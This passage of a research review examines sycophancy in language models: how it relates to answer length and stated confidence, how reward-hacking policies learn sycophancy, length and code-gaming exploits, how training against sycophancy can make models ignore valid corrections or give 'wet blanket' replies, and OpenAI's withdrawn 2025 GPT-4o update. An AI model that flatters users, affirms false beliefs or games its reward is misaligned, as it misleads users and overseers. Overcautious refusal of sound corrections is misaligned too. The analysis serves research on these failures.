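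The Auditor's training suggests a less interesting explanation. Its genuine examples come from a dataset and its exploits come from a policy, so it can do well by recognising any stylistic feature that PPO gives the policy's writing. Two conversational tasks would probably share such features with each other but not with code. If the sycophantic policy also wrote long answers, an Auditor could even learn to detect "sycophancy" by length. Using genuine examples written by the same starting model would make the test stricter.

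Another possible cause of the results for the policies is that the Auditor lowers rewards. Multiplying a reward by a number below 1 acts like a stronger KL penalty and keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which was less sycophantic and less verbose. Even an answer that the Auditor rates 0.82 loses a third of its reward. The Auditor trained on code gaming was only a little better than chance at detecting either sycophancy or verbosity, yet it removed about half of the increase that PPO had caused in each. A KL penalty without any Auditor removed about 40% of both increases.

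The sycophancy and length Auditors each removed about 85% of the increase in the other behaviour, compared with half for the code Auditor. They may have detected something the two exploits have in common, or they may have suppressed more of the reward on conversational answers in general. Helpfulness scores for the policies with a borrowed Auditor would help to tell these explanations apart, because a policy that has learned less should also be less helpful. A comparison with a gate that assigned similar values at random would also help.

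The same problem affects what would otherwise be direct evidence on whether correcting for length reduces sycophancy. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for the remaining quality, and uses only the second. When Beigi and colleagues applied it to their sycophancy task, the sycophancy rate was 51.6%, compared with 72.4% under ordinary PPO. But helpfulness also fell, from 76.8 to 63.4. The plain KL penalty gave a similar trade-off, with 58.3% sycophancy and a helpfulness of 68.2. Most of ODIN's apparent benefit could therefore come from weaker optimisation rather than from removing length from the reward.

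### Learning one exploit does not reliably teach the other

If sycophancy and verbosity were the same exploit, training a Hacker on either should raise both. Beigi and colleagues trained each Hacker on one task and measured how often it exploited each of the three. The rates below are all percentages, so the one for length can't be converted into tokens.

| Exploit measured | Untrained | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length | Trained on code gaming | Trained on all three |
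|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Length exploitation | 8.1% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 31.4% | 78.1% |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Training on sycophancy raised length exploitation by 27 points, but training on length raised sycophancy by less than 6. The averages come from three random seeds and the table has no confidence intervals, so the smaller increase could be chance. After training on all three tasks, length exploitation was much higher than after training on length alone, while sycophancy was slightly lower than after training on sycophancy alone, which fits the same uneven pattern.

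Code gaming raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, about four times as much as length training did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a shared exploit, because code gaming was the behaviour least similar to sycophancy in the reward model's hidden states. Similarity in those hidden states seems to be a poor predictor of which exploits a policy will learn together.

The large effect of sycophancy training on length may come from the reward model rather than from one exploit generalising to the other. The reward model for the sycophancy task was trained on hh-rlhf, the dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Sharma and colleagues analysed. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work that found a positive correlation between length and preference in that dataset. If the reward model learned to prefer longer answers, a Hacker trained against it could earn reward directly for extra words. The result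 would then reflect this reward model more than sycophancy in general. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised padding in maths answers, so a policy trained against one of them might become more sycophantic without becoming longer.

The experiment also doesn't show that the sycophantic answers were the long ones. Beigi and colleagues measured sycophancy on one set of prompts and length on another, so their figures describe two tendencies of the same policy. Testing whether sycophantic answers are longer or shorter requires measuring sycophancy and length on the same answers.

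### Answers to people who were in the wrong

Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison with the Reddit dataset from Cheng and colleagues, using the 2,000 posts about personal disputes where the community judged the poster to be at fault. The dataset contains 14,375 open-ended answers to these posts from eight models by five developers. A judge model had labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's action. Each model had also answered a separate request to say only whether the poster was at fault.

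A simple comparison of average lengths would be misleading. Some models write more than others, and some posts call for more discussion. If a talkative model also endorsed posters unusually often, endorsing answers would look long even if endorsement had no connection with length within any model. Lamparth and colleagues therefore fitted a linear mixed model, a regression that estimates these differences alongside the one of interest:

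length = β₀ + β₁ · S + γ(model) + u(post) + ε.

S is 1 if the answer is sycophantic by the chosen label and 0 if not, and ε is the remaining variation. Each language model has its own constant, γ. Each post has a shift, u, assumed to come from a normal distribution centred on zero. This assumption, called a random intercept, pulls the estimated shift for each post towards zero, so that a post with only a few answers doesn't get an extreme value by chance. The coefficient β₁ is the difference in length, in characters, between sycophantic and other answers, after allowing for the usual length of the model's answers and of answers to the post.

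The table gives β₁ for each label, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row comes from a regression that includes both labels.

| Adjustment | Answer endorses the poster | Separate verdict is "not at fault" |
|---|---|---|
| model only | −73.3 (−88.0 to −58.6) | +9.3 (−5.7 to 24.2) |
| model and post | −124.5 (−140.0 to −108.9) | −15.0 (−30.3 to 0.3) |
| model, post and the other label | −128.7 (−144.8 to −112.6) | +16.7 (1.0 to 32.5) |

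Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, a difference of roughly one twenty-word sentence. Endorsing answers were shorter on average in six of the eight models.

The difference grew from 73 to 125 characters once the regression accounted for which post each answer addressed. Posts that drew more endorsement must also have drawn longer answers, which hid part of the difference. This may be because complicated disputes take longer to discuss and also give a model more grounds for taking the poster's side. A random intercept removes only part of this distortion, so comparing answers within the same post might show a somewhat larger difference.

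### Why the verdict gives a different result

The verdict comes from a separate request, not from the answer whose length is measured. A model's verdict can be "not at fault" even when its open-ended answer criticises the poster. The two labels agreed on 72.1% of answers, compared with about 51% expected by chance given their overall frequencies. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.43. The published rates imply that about 17% of the answers had a lenient verdict but no endorsement in the text, and about 11% had the reverse.

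This mismatch would weaken any link between verdict and length, even if endorsement in the text were strongly linked to length. In the table, adding the endorsement label changes the verdict coefficient from −15.0 to +16.7, which implies that a lenient verdict raises the chance of an endorsing answer by roughly 31.7/128.7, or 25 percentage points, after adjusting for model and post. A difference of 125 characters between endorsing and other answers would then shrink to about 31 when measured through the verdict. The estimate of −15 is even smaller, but most of the gap between the results for the two labels seems to come from the verdict being a weak indicator of what the answer says.

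The endorsement label is clearly the better measure for the question of length, but it has weaknesses. Lamparth and colleagues had to infer from the data which of the judge's codes meant endorsement. They probably got it right, since the opposite reading would leave the two labels agreeing on only 28% of answers. A greater concern is that the judge read the same text whose length the regression predicts. A longer answer has more room for a reservation about the poster's conduct, and a single reservation might stop the judge from calling it an endorsement, so length could affect the label as well as the other way round.

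The analysis also can't separate sycophancy from agreement in general, because it only includes people who were judged to be in the wrong. The dataset has another 2,000 posts outside that group. If models also wrote less when they rightly sided with a blameless poster, short answers would be a sign of agreement but little evidence of whether it was deserved.

### Warmer models affirm more and write less

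A training experiment supports the same conclusion as the Reddit answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, using supervised fine-tuning without a reward model.

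The warm models were on average 7.4 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer to questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When the user added a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"), the increase was 11 points, which Ibrahim and colleagues summarise as warm models being about 40% more likely to affirm incorrect beliefs. Only about 3.6 of the 11 points depend on the user having stated a view, because the warm models would have made the other errors anyway. When users expressed a feeling as well as a false belief, the increase was 12.1 points.

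The warm models' answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original models. This difference in length explains little of the lost accuracy. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so 143 characters would account for about half a point. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.0 points.

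It is less clear why the answers got shorter. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the instruction for rewriting the training examples was to make minimal additions and keep the replies from getting much longer than the originals. The models may therefore have learned the typical length of the original replies, regardless of tone. The two averages also cover all answers, so we can't tell from them whether answers that affirmed a false belief were shorter than those that corrected it.

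A comparison with colder models makes it unlikely that brevity itself causes sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The resulting cold models had consistently lower error rates than the warm models, including when users stated false beliefs. Compared with the original models, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Their directness may have protected against sycophancy and hidden some harm from brevity, but if short answers were generally more sycophantic, the effect should have been visible here.

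### How both patterns can hold

A reward model can make a policy more sycophantic and more verbose even if the policy's sycophantic answers are shorter than its other answers. Suppose that before training, 30% of a policy's replies to mistaken users are short and agree with the user, 10% are long and agree, 20% are short and correct the user, and 40% are long and correct the user. The reward model gives one point for agreeing and one for being long. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies each group's share by e for every point the group earns, then rescales the shares to sum to 100%.

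| Share of replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user | 40% | 55% |
| Are long | 50% | 64% |
| Are long, among those that agree | 25% | 48% |
| Are long, among those that correct | 67% | 84% |

Agreement and length both increase, as they did under PPO in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues. Agreeing replies are still much less likely than correcting ones to be long, as in the Reddit answers. If the reward model had given a point only for agreeing, the share of long replies would have fallen to 40%, because most agreeing replies were already short. Whether replies get longer or shorter therefore depends on what else the reward model favours and on how the behaviours covary in the policy's existing answers.

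In a personal dispute, disagreement can take more words because an answer that finds fault usually has to explain why, and do so tactfully, while an endorsing answer can repeat the poster's account and approve of it. When Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with a model that disagreed with its users, they instructed it to stay polite and empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings, so its replies needed room for sympathy as well as criticism. Lamparth and colleagues note an exploratory finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic answers less often mentioned the other party's point of view. A length penalty on such answers could remove that person's side of the story before the reassurance.

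Sycophantic answers may instead be longer on factual questions where the user merely objects. A model that stands by its answer can say so in one line, while a model that gives in tends to apologise, offer a new answer and invent a justification for it. Beigi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions of this kind, and Lamparth and colleagues used a similar test in the length-penalty experiment. Results from either test may therefore not predict how sycophancy relates to length when people ask a model whether they treated someone badly.

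## Whether agreeing with a user changes the model's stated confidence

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user insists that it is Sydney. The model's confidence in Canberra might fall to 30%, and it might then write, "You're absolutely right, it's Sydney." A researcher who measured the model's confidence before the user spoke could correctly report that it was reasonable. Another, who measured its confidence in Canberra after the pushback, could correctly report that criticism made it underconfident. A third, who measured how confident its final reply sounded, could correctly report that it was overconfident in a wrong answer.

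These quantities can move in opposite directions. If Canberra and Sydney are the only plausible answers, any drop in confidence in Canberra raises confidence in Sydney by the same amount.

### Confidence before the user speaks

If rewarding agreement damaged calibration in general, a model trained to agree should be worse calibrated even on questions where no user states a view. Sahoo (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Each of 3,000 trivia questions in the training prompts came with a wrong answer that the user was "pretty sure" of. The model was trained using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and +0.2 for anything else. For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned a second copy on the correct answers to the same questions. The original model and both fine-tuned copies then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions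 from MMLU. Sahoo measured confidence as the probability each model gave to the option it chose.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE (95% interval) | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 0.042 |

Rewarding agreement raised ECE by only 0.006 over the original model. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 38% of the time, and the result against the neutral control is similar (p = 0.41). The data show no clear change, although the paper's title refers to a collapse. Sahoo acknowledges that the result is not significant and estimates that detecting an effect of this size would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

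The experiment also can't show that sycophancy leaves calibration intact, because the model may never have become sycophantic. In two of three sample replies before training, it corrected the planted answer, and Sahoo does not report how often it agreed afterwards. The reward detected agreement by words such as "right" and "true", and disagreement by words such as "wrong" and "incorrect". The reply "That's not right" contains a listed agreement word and no listed disagreement word, so it would have received the full point. A second reward gave up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely", so even a clear rise in ECE could have come from rewarding confident wording rather than agreement.

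The last column of the table shows ECE after matrix scaling, which re-weights the four option probabilities using a formula fitted to 200 of the questions. Sahoo argues that the reward left damage this correction cannot remove, because the agreeing model still had a higher ECE than the neutral control. But the original model had the highest ECE of the three after correction, and when the formula was fitted to only 50 questions, the agreeing model had a lower ECE than the control (0.077 against 0.108).

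### Confidence after a user suggests an answer

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, measured what happens once the user speaks. They gave models general reasoning and knowledge questions, and also asked them to forecast how unfinished conversations would end, such as whether both sides of a negotiation would be satisfied. Some prompts included a suggested answer. The researchers took the model's confidence rating from 1 to 10, or its token probabilities, and converted it into a probability p that the answer was correct. They scored each p with the Brier score,

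(p − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The table shows results for the forecasting task, where Llama-3.1-8B was right 61.9% of the time without a suggestion. The last column averages over models and uses the stated ratings.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B | Improvement in Brier score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 7.6 |
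| 25% | 34.2% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 93.1% | 12.3 |

When every suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell sharply, yet the confidence estimates improved. Sicilia and colleagues explain that sycophancy can make a model's errors more predictable. Assigning every answer the same probability, equal to the model's accuracy a, gives an average Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.236 at an accuracy of 61.9% and 0.138 at 16.6%. The score therefore falls by almost 0.10, which is an improvement, even though the estimates contain no information about which answers are right.

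This improvement depends on knowing how often users are wrong. Sicilia and colleagues refitted the conversion from ratings to probabilities for each row of the table, so it could account for most answers being wrong when most suggestions were wrong. A user who reads "9 out of 10" doesn't have that correction. The result therefore doesn't show that models become less confident when they follow a bad suggestion.

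The user's stated confidence had a small effect on accuracy. In some prompts the user added "I am about 80% sure I am correct", and in others the figure was 20%. When all the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of the three models tested on questions with known answers fell by 2 to 3 points less if the user was only 20% sure. In the forecasting task, Qwen2-72B's accuracy also fell less (17 points instead of 20), but Mistral-7B's fell by about 42 points either way.

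However, an unsure user could make the model's confidence harder to interpret. In a simulation where users' stated confidence matched their accuracy, the Brier score based on token probabilities improved by 0.9 points when users were 80% sure and worsened by 1.5 points when they were 20% sure. Sicilia and colleagues reduced this problem with SyRoUP, which fits a separate conversion for each kind of user message. With SyRoUP, the estimates explained 5% of the variation in correctness, up from about zero, but only 0.2% when users' stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

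Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, measured answer probabilities more directly. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, confidently endorsing a wrong option. GPT-4 adopted the expert's answer 80% of the time, and GPT-5 4% of the time. On average, GPT-4's probability for the correct option fell by 0.51 and its probability for the expert's option rose by 0.69.

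Celebi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often gains more confidence in the wrong answer than it loses in the right one. But the probabilities of the four options must add up to 1, so the extra 0.18 simply came from the other two wrong options. Most of GPT-4's probability did move to the expert's answer, which shows that it did more than agree politely.

### The model's own first answer

When a model faces an objection, it can usually also see its earlier answer, and either could change its confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the two influences. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and recorded the probability it gave its choice. They then told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was. This adviser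 was fictional, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. In half the trials, they replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx" so it could not see what it had chosen.

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that Gemma should have ended with. If it starts 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence in its first answer should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

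The table shows how far its actual confidence was above or below this standard.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Showing Gemma its own answer made it overconfident. When the answer was hidden, an adviser's disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreement changed it by about the right amount. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance on a two-option question, yet Gemma switched its answer more than half the time after such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

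When Gemma could see its first answer, as in an ordinary chat, it was slightly overconfident even after disagreement, because seeing the answer raised its confidence more than its overreaction to criticism lowered it. It changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when it could not see its first answer. The well-known description of a model that is confident until someone objects and then loses all confidence therefore combines results from two conditions.

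Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this pattern, because a model that simply deferred to others should overweight agreement as well as disagreement. The effect of a visible answer also disappeared when they told Gemma that another model had written it. But advice from another language model may have a different influence than advice from a user.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded to unsupported false claims from different sources. The models adopted a claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but much more often when it came from a source that seemed credible. It made little difference whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer. This suggests that much of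 a model's response to a user's claim is a general response to claims in the prompt, so the results with a fictional adviser are relevant to users too.

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, measured stated confidence in conversations without disagreement. Three models answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" From the first reply to the fifth, stated confidence fell by 3.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.029). It rose by 0.7 points in GPT-5.2 and 0.1 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither change was significant. Each model answered only 15 questions, and almost all of Claude's fall came from five open-ended ones. On factual questions, stated confidence was already 98% to 100%, so it had little room to rise.

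Harshavardhan also argues that repeatedly referring to earlier answers keeps a model's calibration from improving. When Gemini answered the same questions five times in separate conversations, its ECE fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. A model carries no memory between separate conversations, so its second attempt should be no better calibrated than its first, and a drop this large suggests a fault in the scoring. Within a single conversation, Gemini's ECE varied between 0.07 and 0.33 from turn to turn, although Harshavardhan describes it as flat. The study is too small and too inconsistent to establish how a model's earlier answers affect its calibration.

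### Assurance in the wording

Users usually read sentences and not probabilities, and people tend to trust assertive wording. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far the wording follows the user's opinion. They collected 349 claims, including one about the effect of social media on adolescents' mental health, and generated 32 prompts about each. The imagined users ranged from sceptical to convinced but offered no new evidence. Two judge models then estimated how probable the claim seemed from the user's prompt (v) and from the tested model's answer (c). For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

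logit(c) = α + β · logit(v), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The Pander Score is 100 times the average slope β. At a score of 0, the answers convey the same confidence in the claim whatever the user thinks. If an answer to an undecided user conveys 50% confidence, the answer to a user who is 90% sure the claim is true conveys 65% at a score of 28 and 82% at a score of 70.

The table gives August 2026 scores for six leading models, both in conversation and when the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true. The researchers kept only task prompts where the truth of the claim clearly mattered, such as a request to write health advice.

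| Model | Conversation | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

This is the clearest evidence that deferring to a user changes expressed confidence, and many of the shifts would not appear in a count of changed answers. Models sound surer of a claim when the user is convinced of it and less sure when the user doubts it, so sycophancy can add hedges as well as remove them. All 18 models tested deferred more when the user assigned a task, so a model that challenges a false claim in conversation may still repeat it in a report.

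A model can have a low score and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that expressed 99% confidence in a doubtful claim to every user would score 0. Botas and colleagues also point out that a rigid model could score well while ignoring good evidence. The exact scores depend on the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of the models barely changed.

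### Stubbornness as a side effect

A model can become less sycophantic by ignoring all pushback, including valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They trained four open models with DPO and then gave them two kinds of follow-up. After a correct answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" After a wrong answer, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right one. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

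One version of the training rewarded only resistance to pressure, and another also rewarded corrections based on evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Resistance only: gives in | Resistance only: corrects errors | Both goals: gives in | Both goals: corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
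| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The worst result was on fact-checking. Before training, Llama gave in to pressure about 91% of the time and used evidence to correct about 80% of its errors. Training for resistance reduced how often it gave in by a third, but reduced how often it corrected its errors by two thirds. The drop in corrections was almost as large (48.9 points) when the user presented the evidence as a personal opinion. Accuracy on the original question, before any follow-up, also fell by 7.1 points, so the training did more than make the model less likely to change its answers.

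On obscure facts, Llama became both more resistant and better at using evidence, which shows that this trade-off is avoidable. Resistance training made the two Llama models and Gemma 3 give in less on all four datasets, and Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in 9 of these 12 cases. Their count is generous because it includes small losses, such as 3 points on only one of the two evidence tests. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely gave in before training, and resistance training made it give in more on every dataset. Training for both goals improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 cases across the four models.

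Ma and colleagues suggest that giving in to a user and using evidence depend on overlapping parts of a model. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to one behaviour were also among the top 50 for the other. Some of this overlap may only reflect the presence of a second message, because the researchers compared both types of follow-up with a conversation that had no follow-up.

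A different intervention gives stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small open models, then set them to zero. Both models gave in to users less often but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their scores on general tests changed little, and removing random weights of similar size also changed them little.

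The same pattern appears in larger models without any change to their weights. When half of the claims were true corrections and half were false, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a reliable source's claim 27% of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore accepted at most 54% of the reliable source's true claims, and only if it rejected every false one. Instructions against sycophancy, and direct adjustments to the hidden states of the open models, also reduced trust in both users and reliable sources. The drop in trust in users correlated with the drop in trust in reliable sources, at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

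These experiments show that efforts to reduce sycophancy can make models stubborn, but they don't show whether the models also become overconfident. The two are easy to confuse because a model can resist pressure by being surer of its first answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that how often a model changes its answer depends on both how far a claim moves the model and how firmly it already held the answer, and finds that post-training mainly changes how firmly the model holds its answer.

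For example, suppose a user's objection lowers the log-odds of the first answer by 2, whatever the model's initial confidence. A model that starts 80% sure ends at 35% and probably switches, while one that starts 95% sure ends at 72% and keeps its answer. Both respond equally to the objection, but only the first looks sycophantic. If the second model's answers are right only 80% of the time, its apparent resistance comes from overconfidence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference could explain part of the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but it can't as easily explain the reductions within a single model.

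*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting errors depends on how much a model may write before its final answer. A model with room to reason could correct itself even in response to a challenge that contained no new information. Suppressing sycophancy inside the model also reduced this self-correction, by an amount that depended on the length allowed. A developer who shortens replies and trains against sycophancy could therefore remove useful corrections in two ways, and testing either change alone might not reveal the combined loss.

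## Changes to deployed assistants and to their instructions

Companies that run AI assistants usually change many things in a model at once and rarely publish enough detail to separate the effects. In the best-documented case involving sycophancy, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within a week in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback from users. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed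 with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. There it said that the model had flattered people and had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its assistants on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

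A calculation shows how two harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one. One change adds user ratings that favour the flattering reply by 0.6 points, and another halves the weight of the main signal. The reference policy gives the flattering reply 20% of the time, and β is 0.1.

| Change to the reward | Lead of the flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
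|---|---|---|
| none | −1.0 | under 0.01% |
| user ratings added | −0.4 | 0.5% |
| main signal halved | −0.5 | 0.2% |
| both | +0.1 | 40% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find almost no flattery. The numbers here are invented because OpenAI has not published the real weights. The company called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the user ratings, which would have been the obvious way to check that explanation.

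Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran automated tests of its behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Such tests count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn those ratings, so it would probably have done well even if its answers had not improved. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

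Neither account gives figures for the length of the answers or the confidence they expressed, before or after the update. The testers' remark about tone and style suggests that something besides agreement had changed, but OpenAI did not say what. The reference to validating doubts is a reason not to assume that the update made the model sound more confident. A model that echoes its users will sound confident or hesitant depending on how they sound, as Botas and colleagues later found in many other models.

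The rollback can't fill this gap because it restored the old model, reversing any change in length or confidence along with the sycophancy. The Sunday night change to the system prompt would have been more informative, because the same model briefly ran with and without an instruction meant to reduce its sycophancy. OpenAI says the change removed much of the harm but gives no measurements.

### What developers have published since

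According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy by scoring its responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the faster version of GPT-5 (gpt-5-main), and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

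An outside measurement is better evidence than a sycophancy score the model was trained on, because training on a score should improve the model's result on it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues also found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. They instructed both models to write 150 to 200 words, so a difference in length probably doesn't explain the improvement.

OpenAI published the sycophancy scores without the length or stated confidence of the same responses. The system card contains some indirect evidence on confidence from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Subtracting the published shares of right and wrong answers from 100% gives the approximate share each model declined.

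| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| SimpleQA, right | 44% | 46% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 52% | 47% |
| SimpleQA, declined | 4% | 7% |

Sycophancy fell by almost two thirds, but the model was still about as willing to guess. It answered 93% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. This suggests that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy without making a model much more willing to admit ignorance. That willingness changed far more in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, where o4-mini declined about 1% of the questions and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined about 52%. OpenAI had trained its main reasoning model to admit when it could not complete a task, but it gives no sycophancy score for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the effects of that training can't be compared here with those of training against sycophancy.

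Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy and hallucination (invented facts), but adds a qualification about "wet blanket" responses. The term suggests needlessly discouraging replies, a possible side effect of training a model too strongly against flattery. A sycophancy score alone would not detect this problem.

The definition of sycophancy matters here too. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier's criteria were willingness to push back, to maintain a position when challenged, to praise in proportion to merit and to speak frankly. Ma and colleagues found that training against sycophancy can make a model keep its position even when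 the user is right, and a classifier that uses the second criterion might count this as an improvement.

Announcements of newer models also include claims about style that are hard to connect with any of the three behaviours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these models communicate more clearly than earlier versions. Clearer answers could be shorter, less hedged or better organised, and each would have to be measured separately to find out which.

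A system card that reported sycophancy, confidence and length for both the old and the new model would show whether the three had changed together. It wouldn't show whether a fix for one had changed the others, because most successive models differ in many ways. GPT-5, for example, differs from GPT-4o in much more than its training against sycophancy. To isolate the effect of the fix, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it.

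### A separate setting for length

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it also gave developers a way to control length directly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes a "verbosity" setting that can be low, medium (the default) or high. Explicit instructions override it, so a model asked for five paragraphs should write five at any setting, though the setting may affect how long each paragraph is.

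OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a guide for developers, demonstrates the setting on GPT-5 mini with two requests.

| Setting | Tokens for a poem about a boy and his dog | Tokens for a program that sorts a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| low | 560 | 575 |
| medium | 849 | 943 |
| high | 1,288 | 2,381 |

These counts probably include hidden reasoning, because the shortest poem is only about 200 words. The visible answers therefore differ by more than the table shows.

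Despite its name, the verbosity setting controls length and not just padding. The sorting program was a plain script at the low setting, but at the high setting it could also use a second sorting library, check its own results and accept options from the user. Someone who wanted those features would not call them padding. OpenAI's other example, an explanation of why the sky is blue, is closer to a test of padding. The low-verbosity answer already covers the scattering of light, why the sky is not violet and the colour of sunsets. The high-verbosity answer explains these at greater length and adds haze, polarised light and the skies of Mars.

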